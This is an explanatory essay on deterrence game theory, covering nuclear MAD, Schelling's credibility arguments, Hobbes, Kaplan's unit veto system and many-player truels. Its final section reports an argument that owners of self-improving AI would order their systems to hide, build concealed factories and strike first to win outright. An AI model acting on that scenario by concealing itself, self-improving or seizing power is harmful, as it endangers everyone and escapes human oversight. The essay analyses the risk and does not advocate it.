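# Deterrence and Mutual Destruction When Every Individual Can Cause Mass Harm

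## How mutual deterrence works between two armed states

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening the actor with harm that outweighs the gain. Police and parents use it, but most of the theory developed from the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. By the late 1960s, each could destroy the other even after being attacked, so neither stood to gain by attacking. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, or MAD, and it is a common explanation for why the two countries never fought a nuclear war.

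If every person, and not just a few governments, held a weapon of mass destruction, everyone might behave very well, because nobody could attack without risking destruction in return. The arrangement might also collapse within a week. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, compared two imaginary worlds. In the first, virtually every citizen can get weapons powerful enough to destroy the world, but the citizens are peaceniks. The second has a single such weapon, and only a quarter of the population can reach it, but its people are psychopaths. The second world does not seem safer despite having fewer weapons, so the danger depends heavily on what the holders want. A holder is any person or body able to use the weapon without anyone else's consent. Deterrence is supposed to make holders' intentions matter less, because fear of retaliation should restrain even aggressive people. Whether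 it could do so among billions of holders depends on why it works between two.

### Attack and restraint as a game

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that represents how good the outcome is by that player's own standards. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, set this out for any number of players and proposed what is now called a Nash equilibrium. This is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, though the outcome may not be good for any of them.

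In a simple model, two nuclear states, Red and Blue, can each attack or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. Neither has protected its weapons, so a state that strikes alone destroys the other's forces on the ground, escapes retaliation and gains 1, while its victim loses 99. If both strike at once, each loses 50. Only the order of these numbers matters here. Red's payoff comes first in each cell.

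| No second strike | Blue holds back | Blue attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Red holds back** | 0, 0 | −99, 1 |
| **Red attacks** | 1, −99 | −50, −50 |

If Blue waits, Red gets 1 by attacking and 0 by waiting. If Blue attacks, Red loses 50 by attacking too and 99 by waiting. Whatever Blue does, Red does better by attacking, and the same reasoning applies to Blue. This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and in its only equilibrium both attack and lose 50, although neither would have lost anything if both had waited.

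According to *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014), John von Neumann, who co-wrote the founding book of game theory, concluded during the Cold War that the only defensible American policy was to attack the Soviet Union at once. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in 1947 that offence would be the only general means of defence in atomic warfare. Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered preventive war before rejecting it.

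If both states have a second-strike capability, they can retaliate after absorbing an attack, for example with missiles on submarines or in buried concrete silos. A surprise attack then no longer disarms either state, and each loses 99 in any war, whoever starts it.

| Second strike on both sides | Blue holds back | Blue attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Red holds back** | 0, 0 | −99, −99 |
| **Red attacks** | −99, −99 | −99, −99 |

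If Blue holds back, Red keeps 0 by waiting and loses 99 by attacking. If Blue attacks, Red loses 99 either way. Restraint is never the worse choice, and it is much the better one as long as the other side is also holding back. Peace has become an equilibrium. (War is still one too, in the thin sense that a state under attack cannot save itself by holding its fire, but neither state can gain anything by going there.)

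The tables differ in how safe each side's weapons are from attack, though both sides can do terrible damage throughout. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1960), which shaped much of this theory, compares unprotected weapons to the revolver of the Old West, which let either man kill the other but did not assure that both would die. Each man had a reason to draw first and knew that the other did too. If both had been certain to live long enough to shoot back with unimpaired aim, neither would have gained by drawing first. Schelling accepted the odd consequence that a state should shelter its missiles but leave its cities exposed. The cities serve as hostages for good behaviour, and a weapon that can kill people but cannot hit the other side's missiles gives its owner no reason to strike first.

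Deterrence also depends on the size of each arsenal. Suppose, as Schelling did, that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, and that a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate convincingly. An attacker must then fire just over 200 missiles to disarm a state that has 200, more than 800 to disarm one that has 400, and more than 2,400 to disarm one that has 800. On these assumptions, large arsenals are harder to disarm than small ones, and partial disarmament could make war more tempting. A holder with a single weapon would be the easiest to disarm, because one successful hit would leave it unable to retaliate.

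### Fear as a reason to attack

The unprotected game may be too bleak, since it assumes that each side would like to destroy the other if it could do so without consequences. Schelling started from a milder assumption. In his table, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous war 0, and falling victim to surprise −0.5, so each side prefers peace even to a successful surprise attack. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side does best to hold back if the other holds back and to attack if the other attacks, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

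Schelling then added some chance that a state would attack for no good reason, through madness, a mistake, or motives that the other side had misread. If that chance is 20 per cent on each side, restraint remains the better choice, but at 80 per cent it no longer is, and two states that both prefer peace go to war out of fear of each other. With these payoffs the tipping point is 50 per cent. More generally it is 1 − *h*, where *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack on a scale that puts peace at 1, so the tipping point rises as the value of a surprise attack falls.

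Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, turned the same thought into a measure for comparing weapons policies. Daniel Ellsberg was then an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. His "critical risk" is the probability of an enemy attack above which a state would rather strike first:

critical risk = (value of peace − value of striking first) ÷ (value of peace − value of striking second)

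Suppose a state loses nothing if peace holds and 99 if it strikes second, after the enemy has attacked. If it would lose 20 by striking first, the critical risk of enemy attack, above which striking first is the better choice, is 20/99, or about 20 per cent. An ambiguous radar signal in a tense week might then be enough to start a war. If the other side protects its weapons, so that the state would lose 90 by striking first, the critical risk rises to about 91 per cent. When the two losses are equal, it reaches 100 per cent, and the state would wait even if it were sure that an attack was coming.

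Ellsberg applied this to a proposal to place unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. The missiles would add a little to American retaliation, but a Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of them, and they would do great harm in an American first strike. Each side would then have more reason to strike first, and the critical risk would fall for both, so the added missiles would weaken deterrence.

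Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, holds that survivable weapons on both sides, together with the first arms-limitation agreement, had eliminated the Prisoner's Dilemma by the early 1970s. Yet the two states had also avoided nuclear war in the preceding decades, when the weapons were often vulnerable. Field's explanation is that people are not the self-regarding players that textbooks assume. Experimenters regularly find a good deal of cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas that people play only once, where the theory predicts none. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, adds that Schelling, who had trained as a macroeconomist, adapted the idea of "stable" deterrence from his old models of national income, not from game theory. Other strategists then attached the idea to basing plans they already favoured. The second-strike argument is still sound on its own terms, but these findings suggest that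 part of the peace had another source, perhaps a plain reluctance to kill millions. The difference matters for a world of many holders, because governments can improve payoffs by protecting weapons but can only hope for reluctance.

### How likely retaliation must be

Both tables treat retaliation as either certain or impossible. In practice an attacker has to guess. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, derives the point at which the guess tips the decision. Let the attacker gain *B* if nobody retaliates and lose *C* if somebody does, and let *R* be the probability of retaliation. The expected payoff of attacking is

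(1 − *R*)*B* − *RC*.

If holding back is worth 0, the attack pays whenever this is positive, that is, when *B* is greater than *R*(*B* + *C*), or

*R* < *B*/(*B* + *C*).

The fraction on the right is the deterrence threshold, the lowest probability of retaliation at which an attack stops being worthwhile. With *B* = 1 and *C* = 99, the threshold is 1/100. The attack's expected value is zero at a 1 per cent chance of retaliation and −1 at 2 per cent. Nuclear threats can therefore work even when few people quite believe them, because the punishment is so large that a small perceived chance of it is enough to deter. Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of the probability, so even an effective retaliatory force does not deter an attacker who is unaware of it.

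The smaller the punishment, the more certain retaliation must be to deter an attack. The threshold is 10 per cent when *C* = 9, 50 per cent when *C* = 1, and 99 per cent when *C* = 0.01. When *C* = 0, the attack pays unless retaliation is certain, in which case the attacker breaks even. That result depends on retaliation wiping out the gain. If the attacker's aim was the killing itself, the gain survives the punishment and *C* can be negative, in which case even certain retaliation does not deter the attack. An undeterrable actor is a holder whose choice no threat of punishment would change.

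Schelling had reached the same threshold another way, as 1/(1 + *X*) for a gain of 1 and a punishment of *X*, and he used burglars to illustrate its limits. A sufficient chance of prison stops those who steal for money, but a threat of that size does not deter those who steal for fun.

### Why anyone would carry out the threat

In the second table, the attacker loses 99 only if the victim chooses to retaliate, and it is not obvious why the victim would. Firing back will not restore the victim's destroyed cities and may bring on another salvo. Amadae writes that once deterrence has failed, keeping the promise to retaliate would serve no purpose except to murder countless innocent civilians. An attacker who expects the victim to reason this way has little to fear. This is the problem of credibility, which is how far others believe a threat would be carried out. Amadae argues that it helped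 push American policy away from assured destruction and towards plans for fighting and winning a long nuclear war, which Jimmy Carter adopted in 1980. Carter's threat to retaliate lacked credibility partly because of his scruples, since nobody could imagine him ordering the slaughter.

The size of this problem depends on what the threat is meant to prevent. Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), a post on a nuclear policy blog, points out that a threat to answer an all-out nuclear attack in kind is fairly easy to believe, since vengeance is a powerful motive. The attacker would also need to be nearly certain of escaping punishment. With a gain of 1 and a punishment of 99, it would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that a ruined enemy would see no point in revenge before an attack would be worthwhile. The threat was harder to believe in the case of West Berlin, which NATO could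 not defend with ordinary forces, because an American president would have had to invite the destruction of the United States over half a foreign city.

One of Schelling's answers was commitment, which means giving up in advance the freedom to back down. He defined a threat as a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. If someone threatens to blow up everyone in the room unless you close the window, you will close it only if you can see that they have left themselves no choice. A driver who is going too fast to stop has given up the choice in this way. A government can do the same by handing the decision to punish to people who would enjoy it, or by stationing troops where an invader cannot avoid killing them, as the United States did in Europe. Schelling also quotes an old history of India on the Bhats and Charans, bards who carried bullion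 through country where a strong escort would not have been enough. If robbers approached, the bards announced that they would stab themselves, and they had done it often enough that robbers left them alone.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would harm the threatener. He can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he will forfeit if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear to be irrational. He can also actually be irrational, and Ellsberg gives Hitler as an example.

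Schelling's other answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". If a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, the driver cannot credibly promise to crash the car on purpose. But he can speed up, raising the risk of an accident that could kill them both, until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. A crisis between nuclear powers is similar because alerts, tired officials and misread signals can start a war that neither government chose. Troops in Berlin could therefore deter an invasion even if no president would have deliberately launched a nuclear strike to save the city.

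Schelling worked out how large such a risk should be. Suppose the threatener gains 1 if the threat succeeds, loses 99 if it has to carry the threat out, and gets 0 if it makes no threat. Suppose also that 5 per cent of threats fail whatever their size, because the other side never hears of them or does not mind the punishment. Threatening certain retaliation then has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4, which is worse than making no threat. Threatening a 2 per cent chance of retaliation has an expected value of about 0.85, and still exceeds the 1 per cent needed to deter an adversary with *B* = 1 and *C* = 99. The best threat is therefore the smallest one that works, and its expected value falls as the share of people it cannot deter grows.

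### What the argument relies on

Five conditions hold more or less well between two superpowers, and the reasoning above needs all of them.

1. There are few actors. Two states can study each other for decades. A third already complicates matters, because each of the original two must now stay alert against attack from another quarter, and Schelling notes that a mischievous third party might provoke the others into war. (Games with many players bring troubles of their own.)
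2. The victim knows who attacked. Attribution, the work of finding this out, is easy when a missile leaves a visible trail from one country to another. If the retaliation falls on the wrong party, the true attacker pays nothing.
3. The attacker has something to lose, and keeps it by behaving. Schelling observed that threats often cannot control madmen or small children. He also observed that every threat of destruction contains a promise of non-destruction. A state that expects ruin either way has no reason to hold back.
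4. Somebody survives who can retaliate and might be willing to.
5. The holder has reliable control of the weapon, so that it goes off when its owner decides and at no other time.

A state needs retaliatory forces that can survive an attack, but protecting them can make them harder to control. In the 1950s the United States protected its bombers by having them take off at the first warning, and by late 1957 their commander was placing as many as a third of them on fifteen-minute alert. According to Wilson, the Soviet foreign minister complained in 1958 of press reports that bombers had taken off because of meteorites and other objects on radar screens, and asked what would happen if Soviet bombers were in the air as well. Bombers launched on a warning were supposed to turn back unless they received a further order. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* proposed locks on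 the weapons that would open only with coded combinations from responsible commanders.

Aambø's model quantifies the conflict between retaliating reliably and avoiding retaliation after false alarms. Four allies share a weapon, and each votes independently, with an 80 per cent chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 10 per cent chance after a false alarm. If one vote is enough, 99.8 per cent of real attacks bring retaliation, but so do 34 per cent of false alarms. If three must agree, the figures are 82 and 0.4 per cent. If all four must agree, they are 41 and 0.01 per cent. Aambø acknowledges that real allies share intelligence and make the same mistakes, so the false-alarm figures are too optimistic. Still, even 41 per cent is far above a deterrence threshold of 1 per cent, so states that can inflict enormous punishment can be cautious about retaliating. A holder whose punishment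 is mild, or whose enemies care little about it, needs near-certain retaliation and must accept a higher risk of retaliating after a false alarm.

### Killing a person, destroying a city, ending civilization

"A weapon in every hand" can mean very different things, and an argument that works for one weapon may fail for another.

Suppose first that everyone could kill any one chosen person. The victim cannot strike back, so second-strike capability has to belong to other people, such as relatives, neighbours and the police. There are plenty of them, but they must be willing to act and organized enough to do it together. Schelling describes twenty men held up by a robber with six bullets. Together they can overpower him, though he could kill up to six of them. If he announces that he will shoot whoever moves first, and they cannot find a way to move at once, he may control all twenty.

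Cold War strategists had in mind the power to destroy a city. A government can lose Chicago and still have submarines at sea, so it can retaliate. The attacker also survives, at least until the other side retaliates. The points above about thresholds, credibility and protected forces apply most directly to this kind of weapon.

An attack that ends civilization also destroys the attacker, so nobody has to identify the attacker or find the will to retaliate, and the problem of credibility disappears. Torres gives the partial example of a rational North Korean leadership, which would be unlikely to start an all-out nuclear exchange because it could cause a nuclear winter, ruin harvests worldwide and weaken the regime's own control of territory. Doomsday machines, which would make such destruction automatic, are an attempt to use it as a threat. In the formula, *R* is 1, so the attack is worthwhile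 only if *C* is negative, which means that the attacker prefers the ruin to what went before. A threat of retaliation adds no deterrence against such a person.

Fear of a shared disaster does not always restrain people who want to live, either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do all human intellectual work, as a contest for a prize that only the winner gets, in which any player's move may cause a disaster that harms everyone. In a simplified version, moving first is worth *V* − *D* and moving second is worth *S* − *D*, where *V* is the winner's prize, *S* is what the loser gets, and *D* is the expected harm from the disaster. The advantage of moving first is *V* − *S*, which does not depend on *D*, so making the disaster worse does not slow anyone down.

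This result holds only for a player who expects the rival to move anyway. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players can still decide whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint becomes a stable equilibrium once the harm from the disaster outweighs the advantage of going first. The threat of a catastrophe that would kill everyone therefore deters players who believe their own restraint would help prevent it.

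## When every actor can destroy every other

Peace is most likely when everyone with such a weapon is rational, everyone knows who attacked, and every victim can retaliate. These conditions exclude untraceable weapons and people who ignore threats. Whether these conditions would be enough is an old question, since philosophers argued about the equal power to kill long before nuclear weapons existed.

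### Hobbes on equality and fear

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes asked how people would live without a government. He thought they would be roughly equal in the respect that mattered, because the weakest could kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. He expected such people to end up in a war of everyone against everyone, rather than to treat each other with great care.

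People of about equal strength have about equal hopes of getting what they want by force, so they compete, and some also fight for glory. But the cause that matters most here is distrust, which Hobbes called diffidence. A farmer who would be content with her own field cannot tell which of her neighbours want to take it. Waiting to find out could be fatal, so her safest course is to attack first and keep subduing people until nobody is strong enough to threaten her. This gives her neighbours more reason to fear her. Hobbes's solution was a ruler strong enough to punish everybody.

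Gregory Kavka, a philosopher who also wrote about nuclear deterrence, restated this argument in game-theoretic terms in the 1980s. He divided people into "dominators", who want power over others for its own sake, and "moderates", who would be content with peace. The moderates cannot tell who is who, so they have a reason to strike first even if dominators are rare. Jean Hampton, writing at about the same time, objected that neighbours meet repeatedly, and that people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can do well by cooperating with those who cooperated before. In her view, war requires people to be short-sighted or carried away by passion. Peter Vanderschraaf later modelled mixed populations whose members learn from experience, and found that a small share of dominators could draw the moderates into general war. Hampton's objection is also somewhat weaker when the weapons are deadly enough,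 because people killed in the first round cannot punish their attackers later.

Expectations can do this damage even without any dominators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes soldiers facing an enemy attack. A soldier who fears his side will lose wants to get out of harm's way, and one who is sure it will win sees little need to risk his life. If every soldier expects the others to reason this way, the whole army runs before the enemy has fired a shot.

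Hobbes's people, however, have no second-strike capability. Someone killed in their sleep cannot retaliate, so Hobbes's people are in a similar position to two states with unprotected missiles. His conclusion might not hold if people could retaliate even after being killed.

### The unit veto system

The political scientist Morton Kaplan described such a world in *System and Process in International Politics* (1957). The book sets out six models of how states might relate to each other, including a balance of power among half a dozen states of similar size, the two blocs of the Cold War, and a single world state. *Theoretical systems and political realities*, Boulding's review of the book, defines the sixth, the unit veto system, as one in which any actor, however small and weak, can destroy any other before being destroyed itself. Kaplan was evidently thinking of hydrogen bombs in the hands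 of the smallest nations.

Kaplan's balance of power model has a list of rules, such as to stop fighting rather than eliminate an essential state, but his unit veto model depends mainly on every state resisting threats and retaliating if attacked. Kaplan thought the system could last if every state did this. A state that gives in to blackmail breaks the system, because the blackmailer then gains from the threat. Alliances matter less than in the other models because each state can destroy any attacker without help. Others who worked with Kaplan's models were less hopeful, and at least one contemporary judged the system highly unstable.

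Boulding, an economist, compared a world in which every actor can destroy every other to the American West when many people carried a Colt revolver, "the equalizer". The only parallel he could find in economics was an imaginary market in which any firm can take all of another's customers by cutting its price slightly. He mainly criticized Kaplan for ignoring the forces that determine how large a state can usefully be. He thought cheaper ways of delivering destruction were making states less viable, and that perhaps only a world state could now survive.

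The revolver is an awkward comparison, though, because a gunman who fires first usually survives, whereas in Kaplan's stable case the victim always fires back. Boulding also complained that Kaplan did not explain how states come to accept the rules of the balance of power, and the credibility problem leaves a similar gap here.

Unlike a standoff between two superpowers, a world of many actors has bystanders. An attacker that uses its missiles on one victim leaves itself vulnerable to everyone else. That risk might deter an attack even when the victim cannot retaliate, and game theorists have worked out the conditions under which it would.

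### Duels with more than two people

A truel is a duel among three. The economist Martin Shubik included one of the early discussions in a 1954 collection, under the title "Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?", which Kilgour, in *The simultaneous truel*, took up two decades later. Small changes in the rules alter the answer, so it is worth stating them in full. In the version worked out here:

- Every shot kills, and ammunition never runs out.
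- The players take turns in a fixed order. On each turn a player may shoot one other player or pass.
- The game ends when only one player is alive or when everyone still alive has passed in succession.
- Each player wants above all to survive and, after that, to have as few others alive as possible.
- A player who has no reason to prefer one target to another picks at random. Nobody can make a binding deal.

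One solves such a game by working backwards from the smallest number of players. With two left, the player whose turn it is shoots the other and is then safe. With three, anyone who shoots leaves one opponent, who has the next turn and kills the shooter, so all three pass.

A fourth player changes this. If Ann shoots Bob, three people remain, and none of them will shoot, for the reason just given. Cara might like to avenge Bob, but if she shoots Ann, Dan will shoot her. Ann is therefore safe if she shoots. If she passes, somebody else will shoot and may pick her, so she shoots. With five players, Ann's shot leaves four, and the next player will shoot somebody. Ann has a one in three chance of being the target, and since she values survival above everything else, she passes.

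| Players alive | What happens if somebody shoots | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The shooter is alone and safe | Shoot |
| 3 | The other survivor kills the shooter | Pass |
| 4 | Three remain, and nobody shoots again | Shoot |
| 5 | Four remain, and one of them, perhaps the shooter, dies next | Pass |

The pattern continues, with peace when the number of players is odd and killing when it is even. The players in every row are equally well armed and equally keen to live. The outcome changes with whether anyone can punish the shooter without becoming the next victim.

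*Theory of Moves*, a textbook chapter on games in which players think several moves ahead, describes a truel among perfect shots with one bullet each. Nobody fires in that game either, and an exercise asks the student to show that adding a fourth player gives everyone an incentive to shoot. The reason differs slightly. After Ann shoots Bob, she has no bullet left and threatens nobody, so Cara shoots Dan, the only other person still armed. If the game is extended to five players, they hold their fire again. If Ann shot Bob, Cara's best move would be to use her bullet on the unarmed Ann, leaving Dan and Eve to fight each other. The two sets of rules therefore give the same pattern of shooting and restraint from two players to five.

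In a 1973 paper, the computer scientist Donald Knuth reached a different result, that universal passing is optimal only with three players. Chow found the argument unsatisfactory and wrote to Knuth, who agreed that the paper was seriously flawed (*Archive discussion*, a 1996 newsgroup post). Chow also warned that people assume each player has a single optimal strategy, which need not be true with more than two players. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (2024) proves that an equilibrium exists for any number of players when everyone must shoot on every turn, but deterrence is impossible under that rule.

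The five-player result illustrates Chow's worry because it depends on how players choose among equally good targets. If everybody shot the next person in line, Ann could safely kill Bob, because Cara would then kill Dan, leaving Ann as one of three survivors at peace. The five players would no longer be at peace, even though nobody's weapons or preferences had changed.

Restraint at odd numbers also weakens as the group grows. When an odd number *N* of players are alive, the next player kills the shooter with probability 1/(*N* − 2). This is 100 per cent with three players, about 33 per cent with five and about 1 per cent with 101. With 101 players, someone who puts survival above everything else will still pass, but someone willing to run a 1 per cent risk to have two fewer rivals will shoot.

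Other games with the same structure have the same alternation. *King of the Hill* (Dufwenberg and Van Essen 2016) starts from a puzzle about hungry lions lined up before a sleeping lamb. The first lion may eat the lamb, but it then turns into a sleeping lamb itself, which the next lion may eat. The first lion eats the lamb if the number of lions is odd and leaves it alone if the number is even. In *Odd, Enter; Even, Out* (Rasmusen 2017), rivals must pay to challenge the winner of an earlier contest. If the prize is fairly small, nobody enters when the number of rivals is even, and exactly one does when it is odd. Larger prizes make the equilibria more complicated.

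### Deadlines, bad shots and cautious people

Everything so far depends on somebody having a turn after the shooter. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, studied truels that end after a fixed number of rounds and found that in equilibrium somebody always shoots. In a single round where players take turns, the last player can kill without fear of punishment. If the second player expects to be the target, she shoots the last player first, so the danger of the final move leads to earlier shooting. Over several rounds, exactly one player survives if they take turns, and nobody survives if they fire at the same time.

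In *Backward induction is not robust*, Brams and Kilgour found that players shoot from the start when the number of rounds has a known limit, but may never shoot when it has no such limit, even though they know the game will end at some point. Deterrence among many armed people therefore needs a future with no known limit on the number of rounds. An armed person who is about to die of old age, or who believes the world is about to end, may be in something like the last round.

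The outcome is worse still when all three players in the one-bullet truel of *Theory of Moves* choose at once. Each does at least as well by shooting as by holding fire, since holding fire doesn't make the player safer. If they choose their targets at random, each has a one-in-four chance of surviving, because the other two must shoot each other.

Real weapons also miss. *Truel in the Sun* (2020), an account of a survey by Kilgour and Brams, gives the example of Arnold, who hits 30 per cent of the time, Bert, who never misses, and Charlie, who hits half the time. They take turns firing in that order until one is left. If Arnold is allowed to shoot into the air, that is his best first move. Bert will then kill Charlie, his more dangerous opponent, which leaves Arnold one shot at Bert and a 0.30 chance of surviving. If Arnold aims at Bert first, his chance is about 0.28, because if he hits,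 Charlie gets the next shot at him. Aiming at Charlie is also worse than shooting into the air, because if Arnold kills Charlie, Bert will kill Arnold.

*Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* recounts that, for many levels of skill, the worst of three shooters is the most likely to survive because the two better shots aim at each other. So when actors are unequally armed, a stronger weapon can make its owner less safe. The survey also found that pacts are fragile and that unlimited ammunition may help keep the peace.

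These games are harsher than Kaplan's world because a dead player never fires. If every victim could shoot back before dying, a player in a two-person duel would gain nothing by shooting. The same would be true with any number of players, so it would no longer matter whether that number was odd or even. The wish to have fewer rivals matters too, since two people who want only to live can leave each other alone. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023), which concerns repeated duels in which players may hold their fire, quotes Knuth's remark that a player who passes gives the opponent "no reason to shoot back", as far as the opponent's survival is concerned.

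People probably would not calculate all this anyway. Dufwenberg and Van Essen paid students to play a version of the lion game in which a player could "charge the hill" and become king, but risked being dethroned by a later player who did the same. A king at the end got $8, a player who never charged got $4, and a dethroned king got nothing. In the two-person games, about 80 to 87 per cent of players chose as backward reasoning predicts. With three players, 4 per cent did so when everybody moved at once and 24 per cent when they moved in turn. With four players, the figures were 0 and 19 per cent.

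Most of those who departed from the prediction were more cautious, charging only in the last round, when nobody could dethrone them. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people who cannot work out whether an attack is safe tend not to attack. But the stakes were a few dollars, and a player who stayed idle kept the $4 whatever the others did, whereas in Hobbes's world staying idle can get you killed. Practice may not make people more cautious either. Students who had first played the two-person game followed the prediction more often in the three-person game, where the prediction is that somebody charges.

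### A thousand rivals and the urge to strike first

Schelling called the problem Hobbes described the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot. The householder may have the same fears about the burglar, so either may fire in what feels like self-defence.

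More rivals seem bound to make this worse. Let each rival attack with probability *q* over some period, independently of the others. With *M* rivals, the chance that at least one of them attacks is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*M*.

The middle column below gives this chance for *q* = 0.001, and the right column gives it after a successful first strike has removed one rival.

| Rivals | Chance that at least one attacks | Chance after removing one rival |
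|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0% |
| 9 | 0.90% | 0.80% |
| 99 | 9.43% | 9.34% |
| 999 | 63.19% | 63.16% |

With Schelling's payoffs for two states, war became the better choice once the chance of an enemy attack passed 50 per cent. For a holder with 999 rivals, the chance that at least one will attack is well above that, even though each one is very unlikely to. This does not necessarily mean that fear would drive a thousand holders to destroy one another.

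The inference fails because the two-state figures are based on the assumption that a successful first strike ends the danger. That is true when there is one rival, but when there are 999, a successful strike lowers the risk by about 0.04 percentage points and leaves 998 armed rivals who have just seen the attack.

A little algebra gives the exact condition. Take a holder who cares only about survival, and let *r* be the chance that striking one rival gets the striker killed, whether by the victim or by somebody else. The chances of surviving are

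- by waiting: (1 − *q*)^*M*
- by striking one rival: (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)^(*M* − 1)

Striking is better only if *r* is smaller than *q*. The number of rivals cancels out, so having more of them gives no extra reason to attack any particular one. In this example, the strike would have to carry less than a one in a thousand chance of fatal retaliation. Bystanders make that hard. Even if the victim could not respond, *r* would be about 9.5 per cent if each of the other 998 holders had a one in ten thousand chance of punishing the attacker. To bring *r* below *q*, each bystander's chance would have to be about one in a million.

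Hobbes's farmer, however, planned to attack more than one neighbour. Suppose a holder can strike all 999 rivals at once, and each target has a probability *f* of surviving and retaliating. The striker survives with probability (1 − *f*)^999. If *f* is 1 per cent, that is about 0.004 per cent, far below the 37 per cent chance of surviving by waiting. If *f* is 0.01 per cent, the striker has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and attacking everybody becomes the better choice. The two options are equal when *f* equals *q*. Hobbes's argument therefore holds again in full if a weapon can disarm every rival at once with almost perfect reliability.

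Fear of a strike can then make a strike more likely. If a strike on everybody is worthwhile, each holder must expect the others to be planning one, which raises *q* and makes even a fairly unreliable strike start to look better than waiting. Rational holders have no reason to expect a strike from each other when none is worthwhile, so *q* falls until only mistakes and madness contribute to it.

A large crowd also weakens deterrence somewhat for a reason unrelated to striking first. Deterrence relies on holders having a future to lose, and in a large crowd each holder is less likely to survive. If a punishment would mean a loss of 99, but the holder has only a 37 per cent chance of living long enough to feel that loss, the expected loss is about 36. For a gain of 1, the deterrence threshold then rises from 1 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. That is still low, so rational people who value their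 lives would remain deterrable even in a world that was quite likely to kill them.

### What a stable peace would have to survive

People who call such a peace stable may have any of three properties in mind, and it can have one without the others.

- **Equilibrium.** No holder gains by attacking as long as the rest hold back.
- **Robustness to deviants.** The peace survives if a few holders attack anyway, through error, malice or bad reasoning.
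- **Robustness to entry.** The peace survives when new people acquire the weapon.

The three-person truel is at equilibrium when everyone passes, but this equilibrium is not robust to deviation or to new entrants. If one player deviates and kills another, one of the two survivors then kills the other. If a fourth player joins, someone shoots, and three are left again. A larger odd-numbered group withstands deviation better. Among 1,001 players, one deviant shot provokes one more, and the remaining 999 go back to passing.

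Kaplan's system is in equilibrium for any number of states, provided all of them would retaliate. The effect of an attack depends on what the retaliation destroys. If the victim destroys only the attacker, each attack destroys two states and the others survive. If allies join in, or the weapons ruin everybody's harvests, one attack can destroy the whole system. Entry is also risky, because a newcomer may begin with a single weapon and be easy to disarm. Peace could be rational for every state that already had a protected force and still fail each time another state was about to acquire one.

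Bossert and colleagues also ask whether any group of players, acting together, could guarantee its members a better outcome. In truels with simultaneous fire, no group can guarantee its members anything better than the survival of all three, but that outcome is never an equilibrium. An agreement to hold fire would therefore be worth making, but nobody would keep it unless something enforced it.

### Self-improving AI in many hands

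Some writers on AI safety think that artificial general intelligence would produce the weapon that revives Hobbes's argument. A 2024 version of the argument assumes that researchers have worked out how to make such systems do what their owners want. On that assumption, the first systems will probably take orders from particular people, partly because a system that follows instructions is easier to build than one that serves the values of all humanity, and partly because people in charge of such projects like power.

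The next step in the argument is that the first owner probably will not stop others from building their own systems. Stopping them might take sabotage and constant monitoring, could set off a nuclear war, and would require more nerve than most owners have. So the systems spread, including ones that can improve themselves. Sooner or later somebody orders one to hide, build factories underground or away from Earth, improve itself until it finds a winning attack, and strike before anybody else does. In this argument, the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, with a growing number of players, in which whoever attacks first wins. Unlike the owner of a nuclear arsenal, the attacker could be fairly sure of surviving and living well afterwards, and would not need trade or allies.

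One reply is that more armed parties strengthen deterrence, because an aggressor faces a natural alliance of everyone else, and a larger alliance is more likely to include someone who retaliates. If each bystander has an independent 1 per cent chance of retaliating, the chance that at least one does is 7.7 per cent with eight bystanders and 63 per cent with a hundred. The original argument's defender accepted that this might strengthen nuclear deterrence, but thought the gain small, since a nuclear attacker already expects near-total ruin. If a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker, the first few potential retaliators provide most of the deterrence.

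Bystanders may not act independently, either. Like the soldiers who expect their side to win without them, each may leave the punishment to the others, which becomes easier as the crowd grows. More holders also means more potential attackers. The reply is strongest where every holder can be deterred, and adding holders who cannot be deterred only increases the danger.

The two sides differ most over what a first strike could achieve. The threat of retaliation by a hundred parties doesn't deter an attacker who can disarm them all at once, or who can attack so subtly that nobody knows whom to punish. Another objection is that the argument seems inconsistent. If the first attacker can defeat every rival and keep new ones from appearing, the first owner could have done the same, so stopping the spread was not so hard. If that was too hard for the first owner, it will also be hard for a later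 attacker, who has more rivals to beat. The reply was that an act can be feasible but bloody enough that decent people put it off until somebody worse does it.

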